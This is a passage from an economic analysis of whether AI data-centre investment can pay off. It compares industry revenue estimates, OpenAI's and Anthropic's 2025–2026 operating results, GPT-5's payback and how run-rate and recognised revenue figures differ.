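| JPMorgan, 2025 | Over $5 trillion | $650 billion a year | 10% | $0.13 |
| Single cluster, base case | $200 billion, a third of the developer's compute | $198 billion a year | 10% | $0.33 |
| Columbia, 2026 | Nearly $9 trillion, US only | $3.55 trillion a year | 10% | $0.39 |
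| Sequoia, 2024 | About $300 billion | $600 billion over the equipment's life | Not stated | $0.40 |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion a year | $2 trillion a year | Not stated | $0.80 |
| Bain, 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year | $6 trillion a year | Not stated | $0.80 |

Gartner's estimate doesn't fit in the table because it is a running total with a fixed end date.

Three of the methods now give similar figures, between 33 and 40 cents of revenue a year for each dollar of equipment. JPMorgan's figure is far lower because it implies that the equipment lasts 15 years and leaves almost nothing for running costs. Bain's is about twice as high because it assumes that AI companies will need the same ratio of revenue to spending as established cloud businesses.

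If each dollar of spending requires 33 to 40 cents of revenue a year, the $5.5 trillion JPMorgan estimates would require $1.8 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year. This is an upper estimate for 2030, because some of the equipment bought in 2025 and 2026 will have worn out by then. It is roughly three times the revenue JPMorgan says is needed and close to Bain's 2025 figure, which Bain calculated differently.

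### OpenAI's forecast for 2030

OpenAI expects revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). OpenAI was close to completing the first part of a funding round likely to exceed $100 billion, so it had a strong reason to present an optimistic forecast.

If the forecast is right, OpenAI could afford the $200 billion cluster in the base case with about $80 billion to spare. It would be about $20 billion short if the equipment lasted three years, and about $30 billion short of the $313 billion obtained by adding up the developer's costs directly. It could afford the $380 billion cluster only if the buildings lasted much longer than the chips and the company found about $30 billion more.

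A separate check comes from OpenAI, which plans to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. That implies roughly $220 billion in 2030 alone. With revenue of $280 billion that year, compute would take 79%, close to the 80% share in the base case. The remaining $60 billion would have to cover staff, marketing, all other costs and any profit beyond what its suppliers earn. If compute were 56% of OpenAI's costs, as it is at Anthropic now, the company would need about $390 billion in revenue to cover them.

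OpenAI's forecast and its spending plan are therefore consistent only if its other costs grow much more slowly than its compute.

The forecast of $280 billion is much smaller than the industry estimates. Two or three companies with that much revenue each would meet JPMorgan's requirement of $650 billion, but it would take about seven to reach Bain's $2 trillion and more than 20 to reach its $6 trillion. These comparisons should count only what users pay, not the rent that OpenAI pays to cloud companies.

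## Whether models and developers earn back their costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so neither passes the developer test yet. How much that matters depends on where the losses come from. The newsletter Understanding AI compares Amazon with MoviePass, a cinema subscription service. Amazon generally sold CDs for more than it had paid for them, but lost money because it kept expanding into new markets. MoviePass charged $9.95 a month and typically gave customers tickets worth more than that, so each new subscriber added to its losses.

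### Three generations of models

Amodei's argument implies that AI developers are in the same position as Amazon. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*, an August 2025 interview with John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he treated each model as a separate business with its own profit and loss. *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?*, a critique by the investment firm Foundamental, gives his example. A model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. The next costs $1 billion and brings in $2 billion, and the one after that costs $10 billion. The last two rows below show two ways the example could continue.

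| Year | Income from the current model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, if costs grow tenfold again | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
| 2026, if costs stay level | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

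Every model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses more each year until training costs stop multiplying.

The table leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, $200 million of revenue leaves only $100 million, and the first model just breaks even. A better measure is k, the gross profit that a model earns for each dollar spent on developing it. If g is the factor by which development costs grow from one model to the next, then:

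Company's result = (k − g) × cost of the current model

In the version that Amodei gave Patel, k is 3 and g is 10, so a developer whose current model cost $1 billion loses $7 billion. If costs only doubled between models, the same developer would make a profit of $1 billion.

The value of k also depends on how long a model sells. A $1 billion model that earns $2 billion a year in gross profit recovers its cost in six months. If a rival overtakes it after four months, it has earned only $667 million. The commentator Dubach raises this objection to Amodei's example, arguing that if free alternatives match a $10 billion model within six months, the developer may never double its money.

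*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that at a gross margin of 50%, the gross profit from the half of a developer's compute that serves customers pays for the half that does research. This works if total compute stays level. If the total triples each year, however, next year's inference will take half of three times today's compute. A developer that wants to use that much for research now would need 1.5 times all the compute it has today.

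### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Epoch AI tested the argument on GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised the study in March with a higher estimate of inference costs. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for individual models, so Epoch AI counted all of OpenAI's revenue from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December.

| OpenAI during GPT-5's four months | Estimate |
|---|---|
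| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, including free users | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

Gross profit was about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30% (90% confidence interval: 25% to 45%). After the other costs in the table, OpenAI roughly broke even. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under a long-standing agreement, so it probably made a loss even before counting research costs.

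Epoch AI counted GPT-5's development costs as what OpenAI spent on research and development between releasing o3, its previous reasoning model, in April and launching GPT-5. That came to about $5 billion, of which GPT-5 earned back about 40%. At the same monthly gross profit, it would have needed ten months to recover the full amount, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

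Including GPT-5.2 improves the result only a little. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of February 2026 the whole series had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in development costs. Epoch AI thought three more months might close the gap, but at February's rate of $700 million a month it would take more than four.

Amodei's claim looks much more plausible if the cost of a model means only its final training run. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which cost about $350 million on Epoch AI's middle assumptions. GPT-5's gross profit would be more than five times that amount. But OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5 without the experiments that came first. Amodei doesn't specify which cost his stylised figures refer to, and whether models pay for themselves depends largely on which one is used.

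Epoch AI's four-month window also leaves out earlier reasoning-model research that GPT-5 relied on. A company's accounts avoid this problem because they include all of its research, whichever model it was for.

### Anthropic's accounts

The operating results of the two companies have moved far apart in 2026. The percentages are shares of revenue.

| Period | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's operating result |
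|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −$8.1 billion (−175%) | −$20.9 billion (−160%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | −$1.7 billion (−35%) | −$9.3 billion (−163%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +$1.0 billion (8%) | −$12.3 billion (−184%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −$0.6 billion (−3%) | −$13.5 billion (−135%) |

Dina reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024, which later widened. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter of 2026 was the company's only profitable quarter of the past seven.

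Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, which excludes pay in shares and the cost of matching its employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted margin of 19% for the second quarter and 15% for the third. The third-quarter margin amounts to about $2.5 billion, which is $3.1 billion better than the operating result. Donation matching accounts for $2 billion of the difference, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably mostly pay in shares.

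The donations can reasonably be excluded because they have little to do with selling AI. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because without it Anthropic would have to pay its staff more cash. The operating result is therefore the better figure for judging whether the developer earns back its costs.

Neither measure resembles Anthropic's net loss, which reached $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss comes from notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares. As the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost even though Anthropic doesn't pay it to anyone. The net loss is therefore almost useless for judging whether its models earn back their costs.

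The clearest sign of improvement is Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, which the company calls compute efficiency. Tully reports that it rose from about $0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. It fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when compute took 58% of revenue and other costs took 45%, leaving a small loss.

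Compute for research and inference together took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. Even if all of it had served customers, gross margin would have been 52% before other direct costs. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the public filing, put gross margin at about 44%. That now looks too low, unless Anthropic's other direct costs, such as commissions to the cloud companies that resell its models, are large.

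Amodei told Patel that a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. Anthropic's second quarter fits this rule, since the company was short of capacity in the spring. In the third quarter it relieved the shortage with $5 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts, according to its prospectus as quoted by Rijo. If that compute had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even that quarter. The third-quarter loss therefore came partly from buying too little compute in advance, which Amodei's rule doesn't cover.

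### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts its 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.1 billion. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute and owns part of the company. Some of OpenAI's loss is therefore Microsoft's income, which matters for the industry test.

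These accounts suggest that the GPT-5 study was, if anything, too favorable. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 at $15 billion, which leaves about $5.9 billion of the operating loss unexplained. Microsoft's share of revenue would account for about $2.6 billion of that. The remaining $3.3 billion loss is a margin of −25%, near the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's margin before research costs (−30% to 10%).

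OpenAI's gross margin is lower than its margin on paying customers because it includes the cost of serving free users. In 2025 the company spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and nearly as much on free users. Counting the free service as a marketing expense would raise the 2025 gross margin from 33% to about 66%, but it would not change the operating loss. The free service accounts for only about a fifth of that loss.

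Reports of the third quarter of 2026 give two different losses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, in which the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives $13.5 billion. The difference is pay in shares. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), reports that the adjusted figure excludes it and that it came to $2.6 billion in the quarter:

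$10.9 billion + $2.6 billion = $13.5 billion

The same adjustment explains the gap between two loss figures for the second quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives a loss of $12.3 billion including pay in shares. The adjusted loss was $10.1 billion, so that pay was about $2.2 billion.

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% between the two quarters, even though the loss grew by $0.8 billion. Revenue rose by nearly 50%, while adjusted costs rose by about 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. If both had kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would have broken even on this measure about a year later.

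But Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. That is about $12.5 billion a quarter. If adjusted costs rise by another $4 billion in the fourth quarter, the margin will still be about −100%.

OpenAI's margins aren't strictly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. This difference makes a given loss a smaller percentage of Anthropic's revenue, but it can't explain why one company lost $0.6 billion in a quarter and the other lost $13.5 billion.

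### Falling prices and cheaper rivals

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost more than halves in four months, which is how long GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. Developers therefore have little time to charge high prices for a given level of quality before rivals can offer it for much less.

Developers' revenue doesn't have to fall 13-fold, because many customers move to newer models, which cost more than models of the old quality now do. A developer's own inference costs also fall as its methods and chips improve. But competition could push prices down faster than costs fall.

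A price cut can raise a developer's revenue but lower its gross profit. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of AI work at $1 each, and each unit costs 40 cents to serve, for a gross profit of $60. A rival then forces the price down to 50 cents, and usage triples. Revenue rises from $100 to $150, but if each unit still costs 40 cents to serve, gross profit falls to $30. If the unit cost also halves, gross profit rises to $90.

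Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) similarly concludes that AI will keep getting cheaper to provide, but that developers can become profitable only if customers' total spending keeps rising. That spending has mostly risen so far. Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so price cuts offset only about a tenth of the revenue that higher usage added.

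The evidence from OpenAI on whether price cuts raise revenue is mixed. OpenAI cut prices on two recent models after business customers began moving tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, The Next Web reports. Revenue then grew by nearly half in a quarter, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes partly to "aggressive price cuts". But OpenAI released better models at about the same time, so the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate. The flat run rate since September also shows that customers don't always spend more when AI gets cheaper.

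*Open-weight* models put the most direct pressure on prices. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell its output. These companies don't have to recover the cost of training, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of inference. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites Qwen 3.5-35B, which matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks but costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Claude.

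Two models can score the same on selected benchmarks and still differ in usefulness, and Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly despite cheap alternatives. A customer whose employees earn $100 an hour may be willing to pay 30 times as much for a model that makes fewer mistakes. But the best free alternative limits what a developer can charge, as Patel pointed out to Amodei. The developer earns its margin on the difference in quality, and it has to keep doing research to maintain that difference.

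Foundamental compares AI developers to airlines, which are also in a permanent arms race and have taught customers to expect excellent service at low prices. Amodei instead compares the industry to cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four large companies, all with reasonable margins. He told Patel that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, so their developers should be able to avoid a price war more easily.

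Amodei based this on the Cournot model, a standard description of competition between a few firms that each choose how much to produce. In its simplest version, with n identical firms and a straight demand line:

Price − unit cost = (highest price any customer would pay − unit cost) ÷ (n + 1)

With three firms, the markup is a quarter of the gap between the unit cost and the highest price, and with nine it falls to a tenth. Amodei is right that a few firms can keep a margin without forming a monopoly, but the economic model only requires that margin to cover inference. It doesn't guarantee enough gross profit to pay for the next AI model. Open-weight models also increase the number of sellers for any customer who doesn't need the best quality.

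### Moving compute to paying customers

A developer can also improve its financial results by shifting compute from research to serving customers. This raises revenue and leaves its compute bill about the same.

In 2025, OpenAI took in about $1.50 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference, and it used $8.3 billion of compute for research and development. If it had used all of that compute to serve customers instead, at the same revenue per dollar, it would have taken in about $12 billion more. It would still have had an operating loss of more than $8 billion and would have had no successor to GPT-5.

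Moving compute also depends on having customers waiting for it, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. A developer with disappointing sales has no such customers, so the option is most useful to developers that already sell everything they can produce.

In the 2030 example, the developer with the $200 billion cluster spends $100 billion a year on R&D compute, $100 billion on inference and at least $100 billion on staff and other costs. To break even, it needs at least $300 billion of revenue, which requires a gross margin of at least 67% on inference. At a margin of 52%, the minimum that Anthropic's second-quarter accounts imply, its revenue would be $208 billion and it would lose at least $92 billion.

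To close that gap without raising its margin, the developer would have to move $44 billion of compute from research to inference and sell 44% more output. That would leave $56 billion for research, including $20 billion for the final training run.

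## Measuring revenue and its growth

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but figures from the same year can support estimates of their revenue growth ranging from none to more than ninefold a year. Much of the disagreement disappears if each comparison covers both companies and uses the same measure, either run rate or recognised revenue, at the start and end of the period.

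### The two series

The longest consistent series comes from You and Bye, who add the two companies' run rates together.

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | n/a |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

The last growth rate, 7.5-fold a year, is partly an extrapolation. The combined run rate rose 3.5-fold in about seven and a half months, and the annual rate assumes that this pace holds for a full year. Growth may already have been slowing. The run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates are too uncertain to take this literally.

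They suggest that the acceleration in 2026 could be temporary, because it began when coding agents became good enough for wide use. OpenAI's revenue also jumped after it launched ChatGPT, from about $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

Recognised revenue gives a shorter but more reliable series. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, while OpenAI's come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

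| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | n/a |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | 1.75 times |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 1.48 times |

Albergotti (2026) warns in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* that leaked figures rarely match what companies report once they go public. Anthropic's leaked figures have been more accurate. In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported a preliminary figure from documents shown to investors in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, and the prospectus later gave second-quarter revenue as $11.555 billion.

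Anthropic's run rates are also consistent with its recognised revenue. Its run rate passed $47 billion in May, and its revenue for April to June, multiplied by four, was $46 billion. Comparing the two measures can also show how revenue changed within a quarter. The asset manager Evli, citing Bloomberg, says Anthropic's $65 billion run rate was July's revenue multiplied by twelve, which puts July's revenue at $5.4 billion. That leaves $11.5 billion of third-quarter revenue for August and September, an average of just under $5.8 billion a month.

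Anthropic's revenue grew about 4% a month after July, if growth was steady, compared with 18% a month between May and July. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply revenue by less than two and the faster one by seven. The slowdown would be smaller if the $65 billion figure came from the last weeks of July, because revenue for the whole month would then have been lower, but growth had still clearly slowed by the end of the summer.

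On these figures, Anthropic's run rate was about $70 billion in September. OpenAI's was about $50 billion by the end of that month, so the combined run rate was roughly $120 billion, four times its level at the start of the year.

### Why one quarter is a poor guide

Annualizing one quarter's growth means raising it to the fourth power, which magnifies anything unusual about that quarter. Combined growth of 1.75 times in the second quarter becomes 9.4 times a year, and growth of 1.48 times in the third becomes 4.8 times. OpenAI's own annualized growth rose over the same period, from 1.9 times in the second quarter to about five times in the third.

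A quarter's revenue also may not recur. Kahn reports that business customers paying by usage supplied about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to contracts with fixed minimum payments in exchange for lower prices. It expects its growth rate to fluctuate and to decline over time.

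Growth can change quickly. OpenAI's run rate, for example, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. At that level, its fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though the run rate had not risen since September.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that the run rate of its business products had doubled in the third quarter (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026). It also pointed to advertising and cybersecurity as new sources of revenue, and said that AI was still early in realising its economic potential. This is consistent with the flat run rate, because the doubling came before those two months, and new products can grow while older ones shrink. Two months is also too short a period to establish that growth has ended, since OpenAI's revenue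 grew by only 18% in the second quarter before rising by nearly half in the third.

Another source of uncertainty is how OpenAI calculates its run rate, which the company declined to explain to Forlini. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection, based on recent usage, of how much customers will use its products over a year. Such a projection can change before revenue does.

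The choice of period can matter as much as the method. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising business reached a $3 billion run rate after a spike on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. The extra $1 billion would be only 2% of OpenAI's total run rate, but it would be 50% growth for the advertising business, and that growth might last only a few days.

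### Comparing a run rate with a year's sales

The gap between a growing company's year-end run rate and its sales for the year depends on how fast it grows. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g over the year, then:

Year-end run rate ÷ year's sales = ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

For a company growing 20% a year, the ratio of its year-end run rate to its revenue for the year is 1.09, so confusing the two measures does little harm. The ratio is 1.65 for a company that triples its revenue in a year and 2.56 for one that grows tenfold. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its sales for the year at $4.585 billion, about half as much.

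OpenAI's figures for 2025 have caused more confusion. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, but Semafor reported $21 billion and IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) gave $20 billion, both close to its run rate at the end of the year.

These figures are too high to be a year's sales, as OpenAI's earlier run rates show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) puts OpenAI's run rate at $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion in August. At those rates, the company would have sold about $6 billion in the first eight months. To reach $21 billion for the year, it would have needed another $15 billion in four months, a run rate of $45 billion.

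Semafor then compared the $21 billion with a run rate of about $25 billion in 2026 and concluded that growth was slowing to 19%. But even a constant run rate of $25 billion throughout 2026 would have meant growth of about 90% over the correct sales figure for 2025. OpenAI sold $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it sold another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, its sales for the year would be about $35 billion, 2.7 times those of 2025.

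Yearly sales are slow to reflect a change in growth. Suppose Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third and OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion. Their combined sales for 2026 would still be about $85 billion, 4.8 times the $17.7 billion of 2025. Someone who saw only the yearly totals would conclude that growth was as fast as ever, although it would have almost stopped by the autumn.

### Sales through cloud partners

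OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud partners differently, which can change their recorded revenue a great deal. When a customer spends $1 on a model through a partner, OpenAI records about 20 cents in Albergotti's example, while Anthropic would record the full $1 and treat the partner's share as an expense.

Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the sale. A company responsible for delivering the product to the customer is the *principal* and records the full price. A company that only supplies the product or arranges the sale for another seller is an *agent* and records its share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are.

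OpenAI has criticized Anthropic over this difference. In an April 2026 memo to staff, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's run rate "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Morningstar, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, that neither company's run rate would hold up under a proper audit.

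A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only the company's own share would lower its revenue by 6–10%. That would reduce its run rate from $65 billion to $58.5–61 billion, still far above OpenAI's $40 billion at the time.

The adjustment was larger for OpenAI in the spring. Albergotti reports that recording the full price would have added up to $8 billion to its run rate. If OpenAI kept 20% of these sales, customers were spending about $10 billion a year through partners, of which OpenAI counted $2 billion. In April, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales of its models. If most of the $10 billion went through Microsoft, this change cut OpenAI's run rate by up to $2 billion, with no loss of users.

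These differences matter more for comparing the two companies than for measuring growth. If Anthropic's partners take a steady 8% of its revenue, removing that share lowers every quarter's revenue by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged. For the developer test, either method works as long as a developer that counts the full price as revenue also counts the partner's share as a cost.

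### Growth taken from a rival

Anthropic's sales in 2025 were nearly twelve times its 2024 sales of $386 million, but some of this growth probably came from business that OpenAI would otherwise have had. If a company moves a $1 million contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue grows, but the two together have no more money to pay for chips. Adding their revenue together removes this effect.

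Extending each company's trend separately can also exaggerate future growth. Before the surge of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's run rate was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that the two would meet at about $43 billion each in August 2026. If those trends continued for another year, Anthropic would reach $430 billion and OpenAI $146 billion, together 6.7 times their combined run rate a year earlier. Combined growth would then rise to 8.3-fold in the following year, even with each company growing at the same rate as before, because Anthropic would make up more of the total.

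Epoch AI presented this as a simple extrapolation, and noted that both companies expected to grow more slowly in 2026. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times and Anthropic for four times or less. Both have exceeded those figures. Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 were more than seven times its sales in all of 2025, and it overtook OpenAI in the second quarter.

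The combined series still includes any growth the two companies took from other developers, and it misses customers who leave both. Forlini reports that Google's latest model has been gaining market share since late November. If OpenAI's customers are moving to Google, OpenAI's flat revenue is weaker evidence about total demand for AI than it seems.

### Customers that are also investors

Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, supply its computing capacity and resell its models. IDC argues that demand for business applications will determine whether such circular arrangements are a problem for the AI market.

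Most of the circular money inflates cloud companies' revenue rather than developers'. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the investor's data centres. The cloud company's revenue rises by $5 billion, but the developer's doesn't change, because nobody has paid it to use a model.

A developer's revenue can include circular money when an investor buys its models. If Amazon resells Claude to a bank, the bank is the real customer, so the sale is good evidence of demand. Amazon's purchases for its own staff are weaker evidence, because Amazon also benefits when Anthropic's growth raises the value of its stake. Rijo reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than from its entire advertising business.

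An investor's purchase may still be sensible, and the investor might have made it anyway. But an estimate of lasting demand should separate what investors use themselves from what they resell, and headline revenue figures combine the two.

### The rest of the market

Estimates of the whole AI market differ far more than estimates of the two developers' revenue. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025, the largest of which is 40 times the smallest.

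| Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | US businesses' spending on generative AI | $37 billion |
| Sum of sellers' run rates | Worldwide sales, annualised | $100–135 billion |
| IDC | The "AI Solutions" market | $307 billion |
| Gartner | All AI spending worldwide | $1,478 billion |

Dubach argues that each figure is correct for what it covers. However, the broadest figure cannot be used to judge whether AI investment pays, because it includes spending on the equipment. Comparing it with the cost of data centres would count part of that cost as revenue.

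The research group Exponential View has produced a more useful estimate that counts each customer's payment only once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* explains the method with Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models. When a customer pays Cursor $100, about $60 goes to OpenAI or Anthropic, and about $30 of that then goes to a cloud company. Adding up the three companies' revenue would give $190, although the customer paid only $100.

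On this basis, the generative AI industry earned $110 billion in the twelve months to about June 2026 and had a run rate of $175 billion. The run rate is 1.6 times the twelve-month revenue, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of the research on a forum for investment professionals, gives a reasonably close estimate of about 35% a quarter for more than a year, or 3.3 times a year.

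The same summary describes the $110 billion as revenue for 2025 and the $175 billion as the total expected for 2026, which would mean growth of only 59%. Semafor makes the same mistake. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* puts customers' spending in the first quarter of 2026 at about $30 billion. If spending grew 35% a quarter, the total for 2025 was about $60 billion, not $110 billion.

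OpenAI and Anthropic took in $10.4 billion in that first quarter, about 35% of what customers spent. If the market then grew by 35%, their share rose to about 45% in the second quarter. The comparison is rough because some of their revenue comes from companies such as Cursor that resell AI. But it suggests that they grew partly by gaining market share, so the 75% growth in their combined revenue that quarter overstates the industry's growth.

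Chinese developers add little revenue. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their AI revenue includes sales of apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licences, and indirect income from cloud services and advertising.

Chinese models have a much larger share of usage than of revenue. Evli cites Bloomberg's report that their share on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have revenue in the order of only $1 billion. A developer that charges low prices can supply a lot of AI without earning much from it.

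Usage is a poor substitute for revenue when measuring growth. According to *The State of the AI Economy*, each 10% cut in the price of AI output increases usage by 12–18%, which would raise revenue by only 1–6%.

### Why Google's AI revenue is hard to isolate

Google is the largest omission from the combined series. It charges for Gemini through subscriptions and its cloud service, but it also builds the model into its search engine and office software. If an AI answer leads somebody to click on an advertisement, Google earns money, but it would have earned some of that money from an ordinary search. Only the additional revenue should count towards recovering the cost of developing Gemini, and outsiders can't observe what Google would have earned without the model.

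Google's cloud revenue is a poor measure of AI revenue because it includes ordinary computing, the rent Anthropic pays for chips and Google's share of the Claude sales it arranges. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Google's cloud. Anthropic records $100 in revenue, then pays Google a commission and rent for chips. Adding Google's cloud revenue to Anthropic's would count part of the $100 twice.

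Subtracting Anthropic's payments to Google would reduce the double counting, but Google doesn't report them separately. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Google's deal to supply Anthropic with up to a million chips appears in its filings only within the total for its cloud backlog. Exponential View's estimate avoids the double counting by starting from what customers pay, so the industry test can include Google's sales. Applying the developer test to Google would require separate figures for Gemini's revenue and costs.

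## Comparing the growth needed with the growth achieved

A revenue target for 2030 is easier to judge as a yearly growth rate:

Yearly growth factor = (target ÷ current revenue)^(1 ÷ years)

Annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. These rates are for mid-August, the middle of the quarter. A company's 2030 sales will be close to its run rate in the middle of that year, which leaves just under 3.9 years to reach a 2030 target. To reach the base case's $198 billion, Anthropic has to grow by a factor of (198 ÷ 68)^(1 ÷ 3.9), or about 1.3, each year.

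| Target | Who has to reach it | Growth needed each year | Growth needed after one flat year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $198 billion (lean developer, $200 billion cluster) | Anthropic | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| $198 billion | OpenAI | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| $313 billion (same cluster, costs added up directly) | Anthropic | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| $313 billion | OpenAI | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| $280 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | OpenAI, from $50 billion in November | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
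| $650 billion (JPMorgan) | Both together | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| $2 trillion (Bain, 2025) | Both together | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| $6 trillion in 2031 (Bain, 2026) | Both together | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |

The last three targets cover the whole industry, including Google, other developers and companies that sell software built on AI, so comparing them with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone overstates the growth needed. The generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. That would have to multiply by 1.4 each year to reach $650 billion by mid-2030, by 1.8 to reach $2 trillion by the same date, and by 2.0 to reach $6 trillion by mid-2031.

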